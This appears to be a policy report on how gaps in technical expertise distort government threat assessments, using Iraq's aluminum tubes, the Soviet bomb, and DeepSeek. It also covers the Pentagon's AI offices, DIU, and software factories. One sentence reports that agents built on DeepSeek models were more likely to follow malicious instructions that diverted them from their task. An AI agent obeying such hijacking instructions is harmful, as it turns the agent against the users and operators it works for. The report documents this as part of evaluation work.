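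## How missing expertise distorts threat assessment

Officials can misjudge a threat even when no company is trying to sell them something. Intelligence analysts estimate a rival's abilities from fragmentary evidence, such as a seized shipment, a published paper or a satellite photograph, and they need technical knowledge to interpret it. The United States made two well-documented mistakes of this kind about nuclear weapons, overestimating Iraq's program in 2002 and underestimating the Soviet Union's in the 1940s. The record on AI is much shorter, and the best-known case is the official reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

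### Four ways to get an estimate wrong

Suppose an analyst is judging how capable a rival military's AI is, and she learns that one of its laboratories has bought 10,000 advanced chips. If she doesn't know how many chips it takes to train a frontier model, she can't tell whether the laboratory plans to train one or only to run an existing one for its staff, and she will probably take the purchase as confirmation of what she already believed.

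A striking demonstration can mislead an analyst without technical training. A video of 200 drones flying in formation looks like evidence that AI is coordinating them, but each drone may be following a path a programmer set in advance. An engineer would ask what happens when one drone crashes or someone jams the signals.

An analyst may overlook an important development because nobody around her has the expertise to recognize it. A paper that describes a much cheaper way to train AI models, for example, can look like hundreds of others. Such errors are hard to find afterward because nobody argued about the paper or wrote a dissent.

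An agency that gets a technical question right may still be outvoted by agencies with less expertise. Suppose five agencies settle such a question by majority. The specialist agency is right 90 percent of the time, and the other four are each right 55 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 72 percent of the time, so the government would do much better to rely on the specialists alone. In practice, agencies also read one another's reports, so one agency's mistake can spread to the others.

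### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In early 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminum alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter artillery rocket.

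The fullest public account is the *Case Study* published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center relied on four features of the tubes, and the commission found a weakness in each argument.

| Feature | Why it suggested centrifuges | What weakened the argument |
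|---|---|---|
| Material | The alloy is strong enough for fast-spinning rotors | Fourteen countries had made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Dimensions | The walls seemed too thick for a rocket | Iraq's own Nasser 81 tubes had the same diameter and wall thickness |
| Tolerances (how far each tube may vary from its specified size) | They seemed tighter than a rocket needs | They were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy a design |
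| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube seemed high | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the tight tolerances |

The Army center, the government's designated authority on conventional weapons, called the tubes' material and tolerances "highly unlikely" for a rocket, which made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. But the center's rocket analysts did not know the tolerances of the Nasser 81, of the Italian Medusa rocket that Iraq had copied, or of comparable American rockets. They did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions either. The Energy Department had circulated those in an August 2001 report, which the analysts said they never received. Officials who relied on the center's official status would have had no reason to suspect these gaps. According to the commission, the center was used to studying Soviet weapons and had not studied Iraqi ones carefully enough.

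A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, which would have helped settle whether the tubes were for rockets. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided they were for centrifuges.

Whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges was a harder question. The Energy Department's experts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that they could, but that they would enrich uranium inefficiently. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq built with German help before the 1991 Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the department pointed out that no country with a secret weapons program had ever run so many. The tubes would also have needed substantial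 modification, which made little sense if Iraq was insisting on precise dimensions.

The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that aluminum rotors were the only kind it had made without extensive foreign help. The argument was reasonable, and every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. But that agreement gradually came to be treated as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way.

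A CIA contractor spun one tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies reported this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. Further tests in January 2003 at first suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the equipment might have failed, and the contractor issued a correction that the CIA read as proof of strength at 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department was not persuaded. Even a flawless test would have shown only that the tubes were strong enough, not why Iraq wanted them.

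### How the agencies handled the dissent

In October 2002, the agencies gave their joint judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report. An estimate on a subject this complex usually takes several months, but a senator had asked for this one within three weeks. The agencies held one long meeting instead of several rounds of discussion. A committee of nuclear specialists that could have examined the tubes never met, despite several attempts to convene it.

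The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the government's imagery agency sided with the CIA and the DIA. The Energy Department (DOE) and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The estimate recorded their objections but attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies", and readers could not tell from that phrase that the Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges. A senior intelligence official complained to the commission that on such questions the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE".

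The Energy Department weakened its own position by agreeing that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. It rejected the aluminum tubes as evidence and relied on other evidence, including a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. Readers who saw the agencies agree could easily have missed that neither accepted the other's main evidence.

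The public heard even less about the disagreement. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, senior officials spoke in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed, then tried to discredit the dissenters. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed officials, that her staff had heard about the experts' doubts almost a year earlier.

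After the invasion, American investigators in Iraq concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Some evidence was harder to explain. For example, Iraq had accepted cruder homemade tubes for its rockets while still trying to import precise ones, which the investigators attributed to inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate Intelligence Committee decided in 2004 that prewar information had already pointed to rockets. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the Energy Department "the only consistent bright spot".

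### Other explanations for the Iraq error

The government had centrifuge experts, and the CIA consulted some. A book passage in National Review that gives the agency's side says it brought together a "red team" of highly experienced specialists to test its theory. Missing expertise explains the mistake about rockets well, because the people assigned to know about rockets did not. It explains less of the mistake about centrifuges, because specialists were available and the CIA overruled them.

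The government already had the facts needed to compare the aluminum tubes with Iraqi rockets, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain why the agencies misjudged them. But the agencies had so little other information about Iraq's nuclear work that they gave far too much weight to one ambiguous purchase.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure changed any judgment. But it relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and it said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. An Energy Department analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program. Such pressure may have discouraged dissent, but it can't explain why rocket analysts didn't know the size of an Iraqi rocket.

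Bureaucratic interest explains the CIA's slowness to correct itself better than missing expertise does. By March 2005 the agency still had not published a new assessment of the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy, and two analysts who pressed for corrections on Iraq's biological and chemical weapons had to leave their unit.

The commission put most of the blame on a fixed assumption. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and were determined not to repeat the mistake, so they treated evidence that the tubes were for rockets as an Iraqi cover story. Technical knowledge is one of the few things that can correct this kind of self-confirming reasoning. An analyst who knew that the tubes exactly matched those in the Nasser 81 rocket would have had to account for the match, and Iraq's skill at concealment would not have explained it well.

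### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The CIA made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, the agency had repeated its forecast that the most probable date was mid-1953. The forecast had become more precise but less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a CIA historian, traces it back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date, according to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive.

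The analysts who misjudged the Soviet atomic bomb program were nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the American bomb, so a shortage of scientists can't explain the error. Soviet secrecy left them little to study directly, so they estimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain and assumed that its program would move at about the American pace. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the country had little high-grade ore, and the United States and Britain had taken control of most of the supply elsewhere.

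Evidence that didn't fit began arriving in late 1946, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Such calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was no other use for so much of it. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, about 100 times the rate of American production and enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

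In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the other main fuel for bombs. But they estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, counting stocks and reserves, which it would have used up in less than four years at that rate. They concluded that the program must be going badly. But the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals. If the analysts had given the calcium more weight, they would have had a reason to question their uranium estimate. The worst case in the same report, a bomb in January 1950, was only about four months later than the actual date.

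Steury suggests that scientists accustomed to hard data may have distrusted reports from spies. A colleague of the analysts blamed hubris. Neither explanation is proven, but both are consistent with the decision to trust old surveys over a well-placed source whose figures were supported by wartime aerial photographs. The analysts knew how to build a bomb but had less experience judging secret sources. They also used the American program as a timetable for the Soviet one, although the Soviet Union knew from the start that a bomb would work.

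Limited intelligence collection is a stronger rival explanation here than in Iraq, and much of what the analysts missed was espionage. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that the analysts did not yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes declassified records, estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before the analysts' estimate of mid-1953. Espionage therefore accounts for at most about half of the error.

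Steury describes no political pressure to predict a later date for the Soviet bomb. Lack of attention may have contributed to the error, since the CIA's analytical office devoted none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 to the subject. Bureaucratic self-interest showed mainly afterward, when CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter insisted, "I don't think we were taken by surprise".

### DeepSeek's training cost

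US officials now limit China's access to advanced AI chips, much as their predecessors limited Soviet access to uranium. An analyst who estimates China's progress from its chip supply could repeat the 1940s mistake. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones on many tests, and news reports said the company had spent less than $6 million on training. Many people thought analysts had just repeated that mistake.

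The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1. The company calculated that the final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time and multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It said this total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the cost of buying chips. V3's training used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. The billions that American companies were spending on data centers, research and staff covered far more than one training run, so they were not comparable with the $5.576 million.

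Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27 as investors reacted to DeepSeek. President Trump that day called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that a cheaper method would be good news. Two days later, Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and found ways around the chip controls. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models.

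Within days of the market fall, Sacks also called the $6 million figure highly misleading, because it covered at best the final training run. He cited an outside semiconductor analyst, so at least one senior official soon described the number correctly with outside help. The Navy warned its members not to use DeepSeek because of security and ethical concerns, and the warning would have made sense whatever the training had cost.

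The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, published the government's technical evaluation eight months later. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers the cost of using the models but does not examine the training-cost claim. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. One American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance.

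Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". But according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site, the two countries' models scored about equally on science and general knowledge.

CAISI's later work shows more clearly what a capable tester adds. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the developer's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, whose answers a model was less likely to have seen in training. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. An official who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have underestimated the American lead by about six months.

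The size of the lead also depends on the test. V4 scored 90 percent on a set of difficult science questions, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60. CAISI combined its benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4. That gap means GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on tasks where V4 had an even chance.

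CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Two cases don't prove that every Chinese developer exaggerates.

Political interest is a serious rival explanation for what officials said about DeepSeek. Lutnick wanted to promote American AI, and accusing DeepSeek of cheating and calling it far behind both served that aim. But CAISI's testers did not always produce results that helped him. In 2026 they reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

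Limited intelligence collection explains little here, because DeepSeek had published its calculation and anyone could download its models. A lack of government expertise isn't needed to explain the alarm either, since investors who could afford any expert seem to have misread the same number.

### How much of the AI evidence is direct

CAISI's tests are direct evidence that a developer's claims can overstate its model's abilities and that skilled testers can detect this. Officials' public statements about DeepSeek don't reveal what intelligence agencies told them in private. It is unclear whether any agency overestimated or underestimated DeepSeek, or changed a policy because of the training-cost figure. The claim that a lack of expertise distorts government assessments of AI is therefore mostly an inference from older cases like Iraq and the Soviet bomb, and in both cases the government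 had relevant experts.

An agency with good testers can assess published AI models much better than analysts could assess the Soviet nuclear program in 1949 or Iraq's in 2002. U.S. analysts could not run an Iraqi centrifuge, but CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own chips and measure them. A model that a foreign military keeps secret would be much harder to assess. Analysts would again have to rely on purchases, papers and intercepted messages, and a tester who has never worked with secret sources might trust the wrong ones.

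## The Pentagon's central AI office and chief AI officer posts

A department short of AI experts can gather the ones it has in one office that serves the whole department. The Pentagon has had such an office since 2018 and has renamed or moved it three times. The office needs technical staff who can judge AI systems. It also needs some influence over the armed services, which have most of the money and run most of the programs. The table leaves out acting chiefs.

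| Date | Office | Reports to | Chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Joint AI Center | Chief information officer | Jack Shanahan, Michael Groen |
| February 2022 | CDAO | Deputy secretary | Craig Martell, Radha Plumb, Douglas Matty |
| August 2025 | CDAO | Under secretary for research and engineering | Matty, Cameron Stanley |
| November 2026 | Super Intelligence Office | The same under secretary | Stanley |

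### The Joint AI Center

The Joint AI Center's job was to turn AI research into tools that troops could use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it was supposed to run large projects in areas such as equipment maintenance, disaster relief and troops' health. It also had to coordinate every Pentagon AI project that cost more than $15 million a year. Coordinating projects gave the center much less power than approving them would have. If it had found that the Army and Navy were building similar software and neither had wanted to stop, it would probably have needed help from someone more senior.

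It is unclear how many engineers the center employed. The $800 million order that Booz Allen Hamilton received in 2020 suggests that the center relied heavily on contractors. It is also hard to tell whether its budget was enough for its task, because the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they required, as GAO found in 2022.

The center set up a shared platform for AI development, the Joint Common Foundation. By January 2023, officials had merged key parts of it into Advana, the department's data platform. In September 2025, the CDAO confirmed to GAO that support for the Joint Common Foundation had ended. Teams had moved to other tools, so closing it may have been sensible, but much of what staff learned from running it may no longer be useful.

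### The merger that created the CDAO

In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the center to merge with the Defense Digital Service (a small team of software engineers), the office of the chief data officer, and the Advana program. The new CDAO began work in February 2022 and reported directly to Hicks, who said she wanted an "empowered" chief. The deputy secretary runs the department's daily business and can settle disputes between the services, so this reporting line gave the office the strongest formal position it has had.

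The merger brought technical staff together but did not by itself add any to the department. The CDAO did recruit its first permanent chief, Craig Martell, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he had led machine learning. He therefore knew how to build machine-learning systems, which few senior officials do.

The office's authority remained unclear for years. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), Hicks wanted a formal charter by June 1, 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed a staff shortage in the office that publishes Pentagon policy and the need to consult the whole department. More than 60 official documents still named the four old organizations as their owners, and the CDAO's draft policies would have replaced or canceled only six of them.

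The CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. The chief data officer had to work with the CDAO but by law still reported through the chief information officer. In 2024 the two offices were still developing a database to track the department's AI spending. Even a well-staffed office would have struggled under these conditions. For example, the department had not defined what the Navy had to do if a CDAO engineer found a flaw in a Navy system.

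The CDAO replied that it already had guidance for carrying out its strategy. It said the department's "siloed structure" better explained the uneven use of AI, but the inspector general had no evidence to support this. The inspector general had also planned to examine the AI products that the CDAO bought and built, but limited the evaluation to strategy and policy. The findings therefore show that the department defined the office's role poorly, but they do not measure the skill of its engineers.

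The department issued the charter in November 2024, more than two years late. It has not yet published a second directive, which will define how the services and other organizations must work together on AI. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish that directive and an update of the charter by April 2027, almost five years after Hicks's original deadline for the charter.

### Departures and turnover

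The CDAO lost many of its technical staff. In April 2025, Politico reported that nearly all of the Defense Digital Service's staff were resigning. The CDAO also lost senior people that year, including some who had worked on Advana.

It is unclear how many people the CDAO lost in total. According to MeriTalk, the department as a whole approved about 53,200 applications to resign with continued pay, and it hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years because of a hiring freeze. The freeze probably made it harder for the CDAO to replace engineers who left.

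The CDAO has also changed leaders often. Radha Plumb, an economist who succeeded Martell in 2024, left in January 2025. Douglas Matty took over in April and left in December, after about eight months, for another job in the department. ExecutiveGov reports that he joined the Golden Dome missile defense program, while MeriTalk, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that he became the department's chief technologist.

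In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley to lead the Pentagon's central AI office, its fourth permanent chief in less than four years. Stanley had led Project Maven from late 2021 to early 2024. He came from Amazon Web Services, so the one-year ethics rule on former employers would normally keep him out of contracts with Amazon until January 2027.

### The 2025 move: demotion or integration?

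Four months before Matty left, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, said "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." If the Air Force refused to use one of the CDAO's tests, the office's chief would now have to persuade Michael before the dispute could reach Feinberg.

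The Defense Innovation Unit's experience also gave reason for concern. The unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence". Congress later gave it a direct line to the defense secretary.

Feinberg's memo described the move as a way to connect AI research and engineering more closely with the tools troops use. The move was also meant to clarify who would manage and fund the department's AI platforms over the long term. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended it in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the office could concentrate on delivering tools partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office. Mapes had an obvious reason to praise the change, but his example is plausible, since an office with few engineers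 benefits when someone else handles its administration.

The CDAO was active after the move. It opened GenAI.mil four months later, and in March 2026 Feinberg gave it oversight of the Maven Smart System, which suggests he did not mean to sideline the office. The CDAO's own history also lists Swarm Forge, a project with Special Operations Command that put new drone capabilities into use, with trained operators, in 90 days.

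These successes don't settle the argument about authority. Special Operations Command was a willing partner, so Swarm Forge does not show that the CDAO could direct an unwilling service. GenAI.mil spread quickly partly because Hegseth told everyone to use it. The office currently benefits from senior officials who want AI adopted fast. Its weaker reporting line would matter much more if a future under secretary had other interests, because that official could neglect the office without changing any rules.

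### GAO's October 2026 findings

The CDAO has made less progress on checking AI than on delivering it. GAO examined Responsible AI, the department's program for making AI safe and trustworthy so that troops will adopt it, in an October 2026 report. The CDAO writes the program's guidance, and the services and defense agencies carry it out. A small Responsible AI Division inside the CDAO develops tests, tools and policy. It also leads red-teaming of frontier models for the whole department, according to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief.

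In 2023 the Pentagon authorized 10 positions for this work, including an AI ethicist. As of February 2026, the CDAO had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office reorganized after its move under Michael. The reorganization was supposed to speed up AI adoption, but it left the division that checks AI short-staffed. The 70 percent vacancy rate covers only these positions, which are in one part of the CDAO. That division does the work closest to the evaluation an official needs before approving a model.

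In 2022, the Pentagon set out 64 efforts to put its Responsible AI principles into practice. GAO found that 29 of them, or 45 percent, were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times. This is only a rough measure of progress because it counts minor and major tasks equally.

The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where its organizations discuss problems they share. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said the division had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and help with government-wide risk-management resources. The lapse began before the 2025 staff cuts, so the cuts can't be the only cause.

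Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and that Air Force officials found it hard to learn from other organizations' practices while setting up their own oversight. A central office exists largely to solve such problems. Six of the 10 organizations GAO surveyed said that sharing tools and good practices would help them apply the department's principles.

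GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by October 22, according to KJZZ, only eight days after GAO published them.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the department set out its Responsible AI principles in a memo rather than a formal instruction. Project teams understand that they should follow the principles, but the CDAO has a weak basis for requiring it. Four of the 10 officials GAO surveyed said the requirements for their projects did not align with the principles.

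### The Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026. The department said existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley kept his job and still reports to Michael. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that security, purchasing and responsible-use rules stay the same under Marine Corps guidance on the government's new vocabulary. The new name alone therefore gave the office no additional engineers and no new power over the services.

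However, the office may become harder for outsiders to judge. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about it, as the CDAO used to. President Trump has also formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI work across the government. Its members include Michael, so he may represent the Pentagon's AI work at the White House more often than Stanley does.

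### Chief AI officers

April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who promotes the technology, oversees its risks and can waive some safeguards. The guidance does not cover AI in national security systems, such as classified intelligence networks and weapons. An October 2024 presidential memorandum had already directed defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies to appoint chief AI officers who would also deal with those systems. Neither document set a minimum staff or budget for the post.

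Stanley fills this role for the whole Pentagon, and some of its organizations have their own AI officials. Shinego's *US Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role In National Security* describes an April 2025 panel with two of them. Bianca Herlory was the Joint Staff's AI lead, and Wallace Coggins was chief data and AI officer at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants for security clearances. Coggins talked about consolidating the agency's data and using AI to automate routine parts of those investigations.

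In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security named Eric Hysen, already its chief information officer, as its chief AI officer. Agencies often seem to add the AI title to an existing data or technology job in this way. An official chosen like this may know a lot about databases and networks but have never tested a frontier model.

A chief AI officer's authority depends mostly on the agency. If an agency is about to approve a model that summarizes intelligence reports, a chief AI officer with testers and a vote on the decision could hold up the purchase until the model passes. An officer with only the title could ask for test results but would have to trust whatever the company or the program office supplied. Hiring an expert for the post would help, but Cohen and Levinthal's research on companies suggests that the expert's colleagues would still need to understand the advice.

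In response to GAO's 2023 workforce report, the Pentagon promised guidance that would establish chief digital and AI officers across its organizations, with a target of March 2027. Appointing people is easier than settling who is responsible for each system. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first of the 64 Responsible AI efforts they finished was having each organization designate or hire someone to lead the work. Yet some of the project officials in GAO's survey could not say whether anyone would monitor their system in use. Representative Don Bacon similarly complained at a May 2025 hearing that the department often struggles to make clear who is responsible for what.

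Coordination can still help agencies that have no experts. Matthew Kuan Johnson, who runs the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, chairs a working group of the government's Chief AI Officers Council. The group develops resources that help agencies comply with federal AI risk requirements, so an agency without its own testers can borrow methods from one that has them. This is an efficient way to share Johnson's scarce expertise, but the work was probably among the priorities that left his division too busy to convene the Pentagon's own council.

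## The Defense Innovation Unit, software factories and short-term technical service

The Pentagon's central AI office has had trouble keeping engineers in permanent jobs, but the department can also use technical people for a few months or years at a time. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) hires people who know the technology industry to buy its products. Software factories, which are military units that write their own software, teach service members to program. Fellowships and term appointments bring in engineers from outside, usually for one or two years.

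### How DIU buys a prototype

The Pentagon opened the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to reach companies that did not normally sell to the military. Since 2016 the unit has mostly made its purchases through other transaction agreements, which are generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. A small company can therefore win work without first building an accounting system that meets government rules. According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a purchase has five steps.

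1. A military partner, such as the Air Force, brings DIU a problem. DIU's staff work out what the partner needs and whether companies already sell something that could help.
2. DIU publishes a short description of the problem. Companies have about 10 days to reply, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides.
3. DIU and the partner invite the most promising companies to present their ideas, ask the best of them for full proposals and negotiate agreements. This should take 60 to 90 days.
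4. The companies have 12 to 24 months to build and demonstrate their prototypes.
5. If a prototype succeeds and DIU chose the company through competition, the department can award a production contract without competing the work again.

The first and third steps need staff who can judge technology. In the Harmonious Rook project, the Air Force wanted to use commercial data to detect GPS interference. The military partner told GAO that it would have struggled to choose a company without DIU because the AI industry had changed so much. For a project on military communications in space, DIU sorted through 132 proposals and made nine agreements.

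DIU gets this knowledge by recruiting people who have worked in both defense and technology. It also uses reservists, who can serve part time and keep a job at a technology company. Doug Beck, the director until August 2025, had led DIU's reserve unit while he was an executive at Apple. In the January 2026 Department of War memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told DIU to use term-limited appointments as much as the law allows, especially for leaders and technical staff. It is unclear how many reservists DIU has or what share of its employees serve fixed terms.

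### How many prototypes reached production

From fiscal year 2016 to 2023, DIU made 450 prototype agreements worth about $1.7 billion, and its military partners paid more than 90 percent of that. GAO reports that 62 agreements led to production, with a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion. That is 14 percent of all agreements, but DIU reports a success rate of 51 percent because it counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. The higher figure is fairer because many of the 450 prototypes were still unfinished and DIU often pays several companies to work on the same problem. But it counts all production contracts, even small ones.

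Few DIU prototypes reached production in any year, and the number varied, according to coverage of the unit's annual reports in Inside Defense, Breaking Defense (*From prototypes to operations*) and Defense Daily.

| Fiscal year | Prototype agreements | Projects that moved to production |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72 | 8 |
| 2022 | About 81 | 17 |
| 2023 | 90 | 10 |

The Defense Innovation Unit's spending on prototypes rose from $203 million in 2022 to $502.5 million in 2023, while the number of transitions fell from 17 to 10. A prototype takes a year or two, so the 2023 count mostly reflects agreements from earlier years. Drones and other autonomous technology led the 2023 projects, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals*.

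GAO found that DIU also missed its 90-day target on 85 percent of agreements, and that agreements took about 172 days on average. That is still much faster than the two years that VA officials said an ordinary contract can take. The longest delays can come after DIU has finished its part. Two prototypes of a small underwater drone were ready for the Navy in 2019, but the first moved to production only in 2023. DIU officials said the military may fail to find long-term money even for a prototype that works.

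Congress increased DIU's available funding from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024. In September 2024, the unit still had no measurable goals for its new strategy of concentrating on the military's most critical problems. Without such goals, neither DIU nor Congress could tell whether the extra money was helping.

### DIU's leaders and its narrower mission

DIU reported to the under secretary for research and engineering from 2018 until December 2023, when Congress gave its director a direct line to the defense secretary. Beck resigned in August 2025, and *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* (Albon, 2025) reported that the circumstances were unclear. According to Executive Gov's *Owen West Assumes Leadership of Defense Innovation Unit*, Emil Michael then ran DIU as acting director until March 2026. Michael was also the under secretary for research and engineering,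 so DIU was again under the official whose supervision Congress had removed.

Hegseth's memo gave Michael supervision of DIU's budget, planning and strategy but kept the director's legal relationship with the secretary. In May 2026, Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee that the department had realigned DIU "under my leadership". Owen West, the new director, stressed at the same hearing that the law made him a principal staff assistant, a post that reports to the secretary. Both descriptions were accurate, so if they disagreed about a project, West could appeal to Hegseth, but Michael would still oversee DIU's budget.

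West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, narrowed DIU's mission in July. DIU had worked on autonomy, space, human systems, emerging technologies, AI, cyber and energy (Bennet, 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*). It now concentrates on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", networks that connect sensors to weapons. All three use AI, but a command that wants help choosing a language model for its analysts would now probably have to ask the Pentagon's central AI office.

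West left in the autumn to help set up a new command for autonomous warfare. His deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director and reports directly to Hegseth (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*). Metz is the fourth person to lead the unit since August 2025. He spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, and DIU's principal deputy director came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Edwards, 2026, *DIU Announces 5 New Senior Leadership Team Members*). People with this background know which start-ups are serious. They may also know, or have invested in, companies that compete for DIU's money, so the unit depends heavily on ethics rules.

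DIU also helps agencies that have few experts of their own. West (2026) told Congress in *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* that DIU had staff in six combatant commands and was working on a package of services to help companies with security approvals, testing and access to classified systems. Many useful products stall at those stages after the contract is signed.

### Kessel Run

The Air Force set up Kessel Run, its best-known software factory, in Boston in 2017. Airmen worked in pairs with experienced contractors to write code. A government product manager decided what the team should build next and answered to the software's users. Teams released small changes every few weeks instead of delivering a finished system after several years.

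Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'* quotes Ken Kato, one of Kessel Run's first hires, as saying the unit could produce software in three months when other defense organizations took up to three years. Kato helped create the unit, so he is not a neutral judge. But it did deliver under pressure in 2021, when it rapidly expanded Slapshot, a mission planning program, to help organize the evacuation of more than 123,000 people from Afghanistan.

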